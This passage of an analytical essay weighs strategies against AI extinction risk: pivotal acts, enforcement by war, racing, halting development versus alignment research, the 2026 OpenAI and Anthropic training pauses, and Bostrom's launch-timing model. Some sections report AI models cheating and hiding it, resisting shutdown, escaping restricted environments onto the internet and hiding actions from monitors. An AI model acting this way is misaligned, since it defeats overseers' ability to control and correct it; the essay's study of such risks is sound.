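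The reader proposes, among other things, halting the supply of computer chips indefinitely, and giving a researcher methamphetamine and LSD while a colleague controls an electrode in the pleasure centres of his brain. Yudkowsky asks whether the plan is really to do the bad thing and then very probably die anyway. He would rather not damage the reputations of the people gathering resources and watching for a real opportunity.

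The damage a gamble does is easy to overlook when it falls on other people's plans. Suppose a scheme, considered by itself, adds one percentage point to the chance of survival. Suppose it also lowers the chance of a later international agreement from 20% to 15%, and an agreement would raise the chance of survival by 40 points. The reduced chance of agreement lowers the chance of survival by two points, so the scheme lowers it by one point overall. The person planning the scheme may not notice this loss, especially if she has already decided that no agreement will happen.

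Yudkowsky doesn't reject long shots as such, and says he is much more cheerful about those that don't do serious damage when they fail. Garrabrant's argument doesn't count against a long shot that has a 1% chance of working and little effect if it fails.

### One decisive act

The most ambitious gamble is a "pivotal act", in which one team builds a safe and very powerful AI system and uses it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues against this in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He knows people who think that forcibly shutting down all other projects, even without violence, is the best or only way to reduce existential risk. He finds their arguments flawed and thinks the belief harms institutions that hold it.

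A company that openly plans to disable its competitors gives them, and the governments that host them, a reason to move first. If it keeps the plan secret, it has to deceive its partners, and any later promise to cooperate will be hard to believe.

The plan also fits badly with the most common reason for a high p(doom). Someone who says 90% because she thinks alignment is extremely hard should expect the team's own system to be unsafe about nine times out of ten. Even if a safe system always succeeded, the plan would offer a 10% chance of survival, no better than she expected without it. The plan looks much better to someone who thinks that one careful team could solve alignment and that the danger comes from everyone else. A defender can reply that a system built for a single limited task would be easier to control than one trusted with everything. That may be true, but a system that can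 stop every other AI project in the world is not obviously limited.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggests that many people and institutions could bring about the same change through many separate acts. He admits that this takes more coordination but expects it to involve less extreme risk-taking. According to a commenter on Critch's second post, the remaining dispute is that Yudkowsky thinks any decisive act will probably have to include something outside the range of politically acceptable ideas, while Critch thinks humanity can reach safety without that. Yudkowsky objects that Critch's example, an "AI immune system", isn't politically acceptable either.

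Defenders of a decisive act also complain that Critch relies on general rules, such as the rule that heroic interventions rarely solve complicated problems. They say that following this rule would be fatal if AI is the exception. They are right that a rule of thumb can't prove there are no exceptions. But a team that believes it has found one is in the position that the unilateralist's curse describes, and it should want strong agreement from outsiders before acting.

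### Risking war to enforce a ban

In 2023, Yudkowsky proposed in *Time* magazine that governments ban large AI training runs worldwide, be willing to bomb data centres that break the ban, and accept some risk of nuclear war. He meant action by states under an international agreement, not by private individuals.

Whether a high-variance gamble is justified can depend on whether p(doom) is 10% or 90%. Suppose enforcement removes a fifth of the risk from AI but brings a 5% chance of a war that kills three billion people, or 150 million expected deaths. At a p(doom) of 90%, removing a fifth of the risk lowers it by 18 percentage points and saves 1.44 billion lives in expectation. At 10%, it lowers the risk by two points and saves 160 million. Someone whose estimate is 90% should accept the risk of war without much hesitation, while someone whose estimate is 10% could go either way.

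But the case for risking war depends mostly on the assumption that enforcement would remove a fifth of the risk from AI. If it removed only a fiftieth, it would save 144 million expected lives at a p(doom) of 90%, and the risk of war would no longer be worth taking. Enforcement could easily be that ineffective, because governments that are close to war have strong reasons to build AI weapons in secret. One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2022 post imagined that a third world war might be a great thing, since each side would destroy the other's data centres and chip factories. Another pointed out that this would delay AI only briefly.

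The risk of war also depends on who makes the threat. If the major powers have agreed on a ban and published the penalties, a country that considers breaking it knows what will happen, and the others may never have to act. A strike by a single country is much closer to a desperate scheme, because its target can't tell it from an ordinary attack. Whether governments could agree on a halt is a separate question from whether the gamble would be worth the risk.

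### Racing to be first, and cleverer people

A company that fears careless rivals may try to build superintelligence before they do. Imagine that without the company, a rival would get there first and humanity would have a 30% chance of survival. With the company in the race, everybody has less time for safety. The chance of survival is then 50% if the company wins and 20% if the rival does. If the company has a 30% chance of winning, joining the race gives

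0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 20% = 29%,

slightly less than if it had stayed out. It needs at least a one-in-three chance of winning before joining reduces the risk.

The company is a poor judge of these figures, because each competitor can believe that its own caution is what the race needs. OpenAI's founders worried about Google, and Anthropic's founders worried about OpenAI. If five companies join for this reason, at least four of them will lose, and all five will have shortened the time available. A high p(doom) makes the argument for joining more urgent but also weaker, because a company that thinks alignment is very hard should doubt that it can make its own system safe in a hurry.

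Enhancing human intelligence is a milder gamble. Its supporters hope that people much cleverer than today's researchers could solve alignment. Yudkowsky told a reader in 2022 that he didn't think there would be time, but he favoured starting anyway. Children with improved genes would need about 20 years to grow up, so for anyone who expects superintelligence within ten years, the plan is worthless unless something else delays superintelligence. If there is a 10% chance of a long enough delay, and enhancement would then raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, the plan raises the overall chance of survival by two points.

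Procedures to make children more intelligent could injure them, and children can't consent. Some of them might also grow up and choose to build more powerful AI. But a failed attempt would mostly leave humanity's other chances intact, and people would have years to notice problems and stop. Enhancement is therefore much easier to defend at a p(doom) of 50% than a war or a race, even though it is less likely to arrive in time.

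### Violence

In April 2026 somebody attacked the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. No estimate of AI risk justifies such an attack. Thousands of people at several companies and in several countries know how to build advanced AI, so harming one of them wouldn't stop its development, even at a p(doom) of 99%. Such an attack would injure or kill people and give governments and the public a reason to treat everyone who warns about AI as a threat.

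People with very high estimates had made similar arguments long before. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that even wailing about doom in the streets does harm, because it associates the belief with people who can't control themselves. Ladish, who rejected violent plans in his post on outs, was frustrated that readers expected him to say so. He compared it to having to remind people who stand up to bullies not to murder the bullies.

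A commenter answered that plans that do enormous damage are much easier to think of than plans that solve the problem, and that it would take only a few readers drawing the wrong conclusion to cause harm. Ladish accepted the concern but said that people drawn to destructive plans are usually bad at carrying them out, citing the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. The sect still killed more than a dozen people when it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

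## Halting development or doing alignment research

A halt is an indefinite stop to the development of more capable AI, while a pause is a stop of limited length. If governments could agree on a halt, they wouldn't have to bomb anyone's data centres. Some people with a high p(doom) think campaigning for a halt is the best use of their time. Others would rather do alignment research and hope it succeeds before anyone builds superintelligence. A simple model shows that the choice between these options shouldn't depend on the size of the risk.

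### A model with three numbers

Let h be the chance of a halt, s₁ the chance of survival if there is a halt and people get the added time, and s₀ the chance of survival if there isn't. The overall chance of survival is

h × s₁ + (1 − h) × s₀.

Adding one percentage point to h raises this by (s₁ − s₀) of a point, and adding one point to s₀ raises it by (1 − h) of a point.

Suppose the chance of a halt is 5%. A pessimist thinks humanity has a 5% chance of survival without a halt and a 60% chance with one. By her estimates, raising the chance of a halt by one percentage point raises the chance of survival by 0.55 points, or 44 million expected lives. For an optimist who puts the two chances at 80% and 90%, the same change adds only 0.10 points. Raising the chance of survival without a halt by one point adds 0.95 points to overall survival by either estimate, because there is a 95% chance that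 no halt will happen.

| Person | Survival without a halt (s₀) | Survival with a halt (s₁) | p(doom) | Gain from one point of h | Gain from one point of s₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 5% | 60% | 92% | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Optimist | 80% | 90% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Thinks time won't help | 5% | 10% | 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Thinks time is nearly all we need | 40% | 95% | 57% | 0.55 | 0.95 |

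The case for a halt depends on the gap between s₁ and s₀. The third person in the table has the highest p(doom) but the least reason to want a halt. The fourth gains exactly as much from a halt as the pessimist, despite a much lower p(doom). *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a forum post about why people disagree with MIRI, claims that we must shut development down if alignment is very hard and should mainly work on alignment if it is easier. The model supports a commenter's objection that someone with a high p(doom) might expect governments to make things worse, while someone with a low one might still think that ending the race is the safest course.

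Even the pessimist gains more from raising s₀ by a point than from raising h by a point. Campaigning is the better choice for her only if raising h by a point takes less than about 58% of the effort needed to raise s₀ by a point. For the optimist, the threshold is about 11%.

Nobody knows how much work it would take to halt development or to make alignment research succeed, but the success curve allows a rough comparison. Suppose a year's work towards a halt adds 0.2 to the log-odds of a halt, and a year's alignment research adds 0.2 to the log-odds of surviving without one.

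| Person | Gain from campaigning (points) | Gain from research (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist (s₀ = 80%, s₁ = 90%) | 0.10 | 2.86 |
| Pessimist (s₀ = 5%, s₁ = 60%) | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| Deeper pessimist (s₀ = 1%, s₁ = 60%) | 0.61 | 0.21 |

For small amounts of work, campaigning achieves more whenever

h × (s₁ − s₀) > s₀ × (1 − s₀).

With h at 5% and s₁ at 60%, campaigning for a halt gains more than research once s₀ falls below about 3%. The same happens if a halt becomes more likely. If h were 20%, the ordinary pessimist would gain 1.87 points from campaigning and 0.83 from research.

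These results assume that a year of either kind of work moves the log-odds equally, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A donor choosing between the two in 2024 built a similar model with inputs the donor describes as made up. In that model, solving alignment would cost perhaps $100 billion, the field would spend about $1 billion, and money for policy did about three times as much good as money for research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raised the ratio above 1,000, while assuming a nearly even chance of solving alignment without government help brought it below one. The donor had also chosen policy before building the model, so the model is better evidence of how much the answer depends on the inputs than of which option is better.

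In the model, the two kinds of work are more separate than they really are. Research that would be just as useful during a halt raises s₁ along with s₀, so each point it adds is worth a full point. A halt without any research leaves s₁ close to s₀ and so gains very little.

### Why MIRI wants a halt

MIRI began in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because its founders assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment in about 2003. A large research programme it started in 2017 had mostly failed by the end of 2020. In 2023 MIRI began to put policy and public communication ahead of research, and announced the change early in 2024.

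MIRI gave two reasons. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it had expected. In the model, these changes are a fall in s₀ and a rise in h, and both favour campaigning. MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed.

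One member of MIRI dissented, arguing that the organisation was best at research and that governments needed technical work on safety standards more than philosophical arguments. If that is right, some research also raises h. An outside reader predicted that MIRI would fail to influence politics and would put people off technical research.

MIRI doesn't want the halt to last forever, and would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to smarter successors, because they don't expect today's researchers to solve it even with more time. Their s₁ therefore depends on enhancement working and on the halt lasting for the decades it might take.

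The most detailed account of the alternatives is *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI. It sorts about 400 research questions under four scenarios for how the world might respond to advanced AI, and rates each scenario for four dangers.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop AI development, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
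| US National Project | The US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies carry on with little government intervention | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Countries slow one another down by threatening to sabotage AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a stable global dictatorship. Barnett and Scher think the Light-Touch scenario, which is closest to the present, can't last, because governments will step in once AI matters enough to their armies and economies. The Threat of Sabotage scenario is stable only if countries can see into one another's projects and disrupt them. A national project would have to meet seven challenges, including keeping its lead, avoiding war, building aligned systems and preventing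 a seizure of power at home. If it had an independent 80% chance of meeting each, it would have only a 21% chance of meeting all seven.

The same arithmetic counts against a halt. Governments have to recognise the danger, agree on terms, detect cheating and keep the agreement going, and then somebody has to use the time well. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 33%. The ratings in the table leave this out because they describe the risks in each scenario once it exists. The "low" rating for a halt is a judgement about s₁, not h, though Barnett and Scher do list "difficult to implement" and "not a complete strategy" among a halt's drawbacks.

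### Whether a halt is attainable

The most common objection to a halt is that it won't happen. According to the forum post on MIRI's strategy, there is almost no chance that humanity will give up the rewards of powerful AI. In a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, one commenter argued that policymakers could map what a nuclear bomb would destroy, but nobody could give them comparable data about superintelligence. Any country that secretly broke an agreement to halt could also expect enormous wealth and military power.

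Another participant replied with a list of valuable technologies that people had slowed or abandoned over safety or ethics. American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. Scientists have mostly avoided human cloning and the genetic modification of babies, even in countries that have no agreement with one another to do so. These cases show that people sometimes forgo profitable technologies. They are weaker evidence about a technology that might let one country dominate the rest, because a strep vaccine, for example, offers no military advantage.

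Supporters of a halt can accept that h is low. In the first version of the model, an extra point of h has the same value whether a halt starts out 1% or 30% likely. A low h weakens their case only if it also makes the next point harder to gain, as it does on the success curve. There, the pessimist would gain only about 0.12 points from a year of campaigning at an h of 1%, compared with 0.57 at 5%.

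A halt might also fail after it starts. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, more people will be able to build dangerous systems. One supporter of a pause admitted in the 2023 debate that nobody knew how to enforce it for more than a few years. Suppose the pessimist thinks a halt has a 50% chance of collapsing before anyone has used the extra time, leaving the chance of survival at 5%. Her s₁ then falls from 60% to 32.5%, and an extra point of h is worth half as much as before.

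A failed campaign could also do harm. Gyges's collection of arguments against a ban, *Against Doom & Pause AI*, quotes the policy writer Leicht, who thinks that campaigns for a pause will probably fail and leave the politics of AI much worse. If a campaign adds one point to h but makes politicians less willing to support ordinary safety rules, it does more harm than good for the pessimist if it lowers s₀ by more than about 0.6 points, and for the optimist if it lowers s₀ by more than about 0.1 points. A campaign could also make politicians more willing to support those rules, because asking for a halt shows that the people who warn about extinction mean what they say, and it might make milder rules look moderate.

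### Who would get ahead

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes people can build it safely.

The first reason applies to a stop that covers only some developers. If careful companies stop and careless ones carry on, survival could be less likely than if nobody had stopped. Suppose the optimist's 80% chance of survival depends on careful companies staying in the lead, and would fall to 50% if they dropped out. A partial stop would then lower it by 30 percentage points. The pessimist expects even careful companies to fail 95% of the time, so a partial stop can lower her estimate by at most five points. This is one reason the two react so differently to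 the argument about China.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that the worry about authoritarian states counts only against an American pause that China doesn't join. He repeats the writer Scott Alexander's request that Amodei say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone. If Amodei thinks it would, he disagrees with the supporters of a halt mainly about h. If he doesn't, his case rests on the benefits lost by delay and on his confidence that people can build AI safely, which is a claim about s₀.

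Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes a plan that accounts for the worry about China. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and they would then go as slowly as they could without losing.

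Amodei and Lifland agree that the American lead is short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that it is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, which he takes as a reason not to stop. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and that with such a short lead the United States can't get that time without an agreement. Which of them is right depends on how long alignment will take.

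According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei thinks any agreement with an authoritarian government has to deal with secret violations. A halt would need a way to catch them, but so would the slower pace he wants countries to coordinate. If inspectors can tell whether China is keeping to an agreed pace, they can probably tell whether it has stopped.

### What researchers would study during a halt

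If Anthropic is right that some dangers might appear only in the most capable models, a halt would keep safety researchers from studying the models they most need to understand.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, a page in an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They see no reason in principle why humanity couldn't build an aligned superintelligence, but they think the current approach is a dead end because developers grow AI systems with almost no understanding of what happens inside them. Existing models have threatened users, cheated and tried to hide it, and resisted shutdown in experiments, and nobody can fully explain why. Researchers could spend decades studying these cases. Yudkowsky and Soares say that any executive who built AI only so that people could study it has succeeded and "can stop pushing".

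This is a convincing answer to anyone who says that researchers would run out of things to do. It is less convincing against Hubinger's worry that the hardest problems will appear only in systems too clever for people to understand. If he is right, researchers could understand today's models thoroughly and still be unprepared, and s₁ would be lower than supporters of a halt expect. But carrying on would also be dangerous, because developers would first meet the hardest problems in a system they might not be able to control.

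The donor who compared research with policy suggests a compromise. Companies could learn nearly as much from models three-quarters as good as the best, or do their safety research on a competitor's model. A company that needed a more capable model could first learn everything possible from the one it has, publish a plan describing what it expects to learn from the new one, and build it only if outside researchers found the plan reasonable. This would test whether safety is the company's reason for building it.

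Many people would rather keep developing AI and stop when tests reveal a dangerous ability. One participant in the 2023 debate answered that the disagreement is mostly about when to pause, since a failed test is useful only if somebody then stops. He compared relying on tests to walking towards an abyss in thick mist and planning to halt at the edge. Someone else replied that each round of tests thins the mist, and that the results could persuade sceptics. Both points are reasonable, but governments and companies would need time to organise a stop and are unlikely to manage it within a week of a failed test.

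### Whether alignment is tractable

If alignment is fairly easy, s₀ is already high and a halt adds little. In support of this view, Gyges cites the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who believes that aligning agents like today's language models is "fairly straightforward" and that ordinary research has a good chance of succeeding within ten years. Gyges adds that ten years ago computers couldn't understand what people meant or wanted, and now they can. Gyges also argues that training takes so much electricity and computing power that nobody can build a superintelligence in a basement, and that only about five companies work at the frontier.

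These arguments support a halt more than Gyges intends. Five companies with enormous data centres are much easier to inspect than thousands of people with laptops. And if alignment takes ten years, it may not be finished before AI smarter than the smartest humans arrives, which Barnett and Scher think might happen in the 2020s or 2030s. Someone who accepts both forecasts could give alignment an 80% chance of success with ten years of work and a 30% chance with three. The gap between s₁ and s₀ would then be 50 percentage points, almost as large as the pessimist's.

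A system that understands human values also won't necessarily act on them. According to the forum post on MIRI's strategy, language models' grasp of values is good news, but more capable systems will probably differ from these models enough that most of the difficulty remains. Optimists often miss another premise in the post, a concern that technical progress alone wouldn't resolve. MIRI's leaders think people might fail even if alignment is fairly easy, because rival teams cut corners and clever people do foolish things under pressure.

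The incidents of 2026 are evidence about how well companies control the systems they already have. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to escape their restricted environments. OpenAI fixed the flaws and reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use without its monitors detecting them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

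The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the groups hadn't verified this.

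These episodes show that engineers can find and repair weaknesses quickly once they look, which is encouraging for s₀. But most of the repairs were to the containers around the models, so they don't show that anyone can make a model that wouldn't try to get out. A more capable model might also find flaws that these agents missed. OpenAI reports that its models have become harder to monitor as they become more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

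AI companies also plan to have AI systems do much of the safety research, which could raise s₀ quickly if it works. Lifland calls these plans nebulous and doesn't think they put us within a year or two of high confidence in aligned superintelligence. Meanwhile, UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that a METR study from November found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. If safety research doesn't get a similar boost, it will fall further behind capabilities each year. Even if it does, people will still have to check the results, and an AI system that researchers can't trust is poorly suited to judging whether its successor is safe.

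### What the companies did in 2026

Two leading AI companies have now halted development for safety reasons, though only briefly. Until 2026, it was easy to believe that none ever would.

OpenAI was the first company to pause training. Its August explanation, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, gives two reasons. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and early tests suggested that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety rules. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company was pausing frontier training efforts and moving resources to safety. In September, after the research model got onto the internet, OpenAI again suspended training of its most capable models, then resumed 11 days later, on 1 October. It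 had also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. On 30 November, though, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), he stressed that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) calls the company's stock market debut 11 days earlier the largest initial public offering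 on record.

The withdrawal of the pledge is good evidence that a company won't keep a promise that puts it at a disadvantage when its rivals haven't made the same one. The company may still stop at times, as events in November proved, but a company that delays voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would find this out, and without a published test, outsiders can't tell whether the condition has been met.

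The delays also postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than their stated length. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week delay puts them off by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks the true effect is slightly larger. Even so, a company could announce such a delay every year and hardly change when superintelligence arrives. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve its successors. If it did this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects that to gain two to four weeks.

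Even a short delay can be useful. Anthropic used its delay to move more people to safety work and to fix over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to UNN. The delay therefore looks more like safety work that raises s₀ than like a small halt. Nobody has shown that a much longer halt would produce progress on alignment at the same rate, and fixing known kinds of software flaws is a far better understood task than solving alignment.

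The clearest lesson about the chance of a halt is that pausing can put a developer at a disadvantage. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and thinks every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

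Such statements suggest that the companies would resist an agreement less than they would have a few years ago, but they are easy to make, and neither company supports a halt now. An 11-day pause shows that engineers can turn off a training run and that the company survives. Both companies stopped on terms they set themselves, however, and neither had to trust a competitor, submit to inspectors from another country or give up the technology for years. Governments negotiating a halt would have to deal with all three problems.

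Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than the companies. They have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). With two named sponsors, the bill is a long way from becoming law, and an American law wouldn't bind China. If it passed, it could be the first step towards an international halt or the partial stop that Amodei fears.

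## How long a delay is worth at different levels of risk

A halt gives researchers time for safety work, but about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might be able to cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that because of these deaths, even someone with a very high p(doom) might want only a short delay, or none.

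Bostrom compares AI development to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He objects to comparing it to Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play is safe. A woman with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation she has only months left. She can delay it in the hope of finding a better surgeon, but she might die first.

His calculations take a person-affecting view, which counts only benefits and harms to people who exist or will exist regardless of what we choose. In practice, he counts the people alive now. The choice is surprising because his earlier work stressed the enormous value of the far future, and he says he wouldn't endorse this view all things considered.

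### Launching now or never

Suppose people alive today have an average of L₀ years left without superintelligence, and would have L₁ after a successful launch. Let p be the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching now gives each person (1 − p)L₁ years on average, so it beats never launching if

(1 − p)L₁ > L₀, or p < 1 − L₀/L₁.

Bostrom puts L₀ at 40 years, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. For L₁ he assumes that new medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. The highest acceptable risk is

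1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%,

which agrees with the 97% he gives. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, it would be 33.3%.

The higher the risk, the longer people would have to live after a successful launch to justify it. At a p(doom) of 10%, a successful launch has to raise the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to just over 44, which would take only a modest improvement in medicine. At 50% the average has to reach 80 years, and at 90% it has to reach 400, which would take something close to an end to ageing.

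The averages don't show who gets the treatment. If it reached only one person in a hundred, L₁ would be 53.6 years and the limit would fall to 25%. One reader of the paper imagines that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires get it, which would lower the limit to about one in 80,000.

The calculation also treats death as the worst possible result. Another reader thinks powerful people could use an obedient superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Suppose a launch has a 25% chance of giving people 1,400 good years, a 50% chance of killing everyone and a 25% chance of giving people 1,400 equally bad years. The good and bad years cancel out, so never launching is better. If every failure meant a quick death instead, the same 25% chance of success would easily justify the launch.

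### Waiting for a safer launch

Even MIRI wants humanity to build superintelligence eventually, so "now" and "never" are an odd pair of options. Bostrom's next model lets people choose a launch date. In the model, the risk from launching falls by a constant proportion each year as safety work advances, and people die at a constant rate during the wait.

Let m₀ = 1/L₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ = 1/L₁ the rate afterwards, and let g be the rate at which the risk falls. A short wait costs the lives of people who die before the launch and would have survived it, a loss of m₀(1 − p)L₁ years per person for each year of waiting. It gains the year itself and a safer launch, worth 1 + gpL₁. The two are equal when

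p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + g).

People should wait while the risk is above this threshold and launch once it falls below. The starting risk doesn't appear in the formula, so a pessimist and an optimist who agree about the speed of safety work should launch at the same level of risk, though the pessimist has to wait longer to reach it.

The table gives this threshold, followed by the best delay for five starting risks. The delays are Bostrom's, with one correction.

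| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

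The 31.4 years at the end of the second row is a corrected figure. The online text of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has 14.3, the same figure as for a starting risk of 80%. A reader who rebuilt the model noticed the error and got 31.4, which the formula also gives.

The longest delays occur when the risk is high and safety work is slow but still useful. If the work is very fast, people don't need to wait long. If it makes no progress, a temporary delay has no benefit, so the choice is again between now and never, and Bostrom's model recommends never at a starting risk of 99%.

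If the model recommends a three-year delay this year, it will recommend two years next year, because a year of safety work brings the risk closer to the threshold. The reader who found the error also worries that people would never launch, wrongly arguing that the model will recommend three years again next year because it counts only whoever is alive at the time.

The death rate is a more serious problem. In Bostrom's model, people live 40 more years on average and the death rate is constant, so 2.5% of people must die every year. With eight billion people, that is 200 million deaths a year. In reality, 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8%. Most people die old, so many of the deaths in the model come decades too early, which makes short delays look more harmful than they are.

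The correction matters a lot at moderate estimates. If the risk falls by 10% a year, a death rate of 0.8% lowers the launch threshold from 18.6% to about 6%. Someone who starts with a 20% risk should wait roughly ten years instead of eight months, and someone who starts with a 10% risk should wait about four years instead of launching at once. The 97% limit doesn't change, because it depends on how long people live on average, not on when they die.

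### How much a distant year is worth

The 97% limit treats a year of life in the 2900s as being worth as much to you as next year. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes a year of life a century from now worth about a twentieth of one today. The 40 years then count as 1/(0.025 + 0.03) = 18.2, and the 1,400 as 1/(0.0007 + 0.03) = 32.6. The highest acceptable risk falls to

1 − 18.2/32.6 = 44%.

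If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises again, to 72%. Someone with a p(doom) of 60% could therefore support or oppose an immediate launch, depending on how impatient she is and how much better she expects life to become.

Bostrom's last adjustment makes extra years worth less as a life gets longer. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, and those who refuse treat the added years as worth less than the ones they already expect. This table gives his delays as he adds each assumption to the ones before it.

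| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year, from 50% | 1% a year, from 80% | 10% a year, from 50% | 10% a year, from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | None | 14.3 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 75.8 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | None | 27.1 years | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years lose value | 4.4 years | 31.7 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

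At a starting risk of 50%, the worthwhile delay is between about 7 and 11 years when the risk falls by 10% a year. When it falls by only 1% a year, the worthwhile delay ranges from none to 29 years. Most people alive today will not live another 76 years, so for them a delay that long is practically the same as never.

The economist Charles Jones modelled a similar choice in 2024. As Bostrom summarises the model, a planner decides how long to run an AI system that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year. The planner's choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the planner accepts a much higher total risk if the AI also reduces mortality. This fits Bostrom's results. People who are already comfortable have little reason to risk their lives for more money, but they may accept a large risk for centuries of extra life.

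### A pause at the end

In the model so far, safety work always proceeds at the same pace and people could launch superintelligence today. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also has a version in which researchers must first build the system and then choose how long to wait before deploying it. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then test it and use it to help them.

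In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The first two stages together cut the risk almost in half. If the system already exists, the best pause lasts 3.6 months at a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years at 80% or more.

Under these assumptions, if the system is still five years away, it is worth hurrying to build it. At a starting risk of 50%, people should skip the five years if they can, then pause for 1.3 years before deployment. At 80%, they should deploy about two years after the system would have existed without hurrying. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He also lists many ways a badly designed pause could do harm.

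The advice depends on a guess about when safety work is most productive, and the supporting numbers are invented. If a system that people don't yet know how to control can escape or deceive its testers, the period when safety work goes fastest is also the most dangerous. The advice also requires someone to be willing to pause at the end. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead, but he estimates that any lead today is a few months. A pause of 1.3 years, let alone 6.3, would need an agreement between competitors, and a race to build the system sooner would make that agreement harder to reach.

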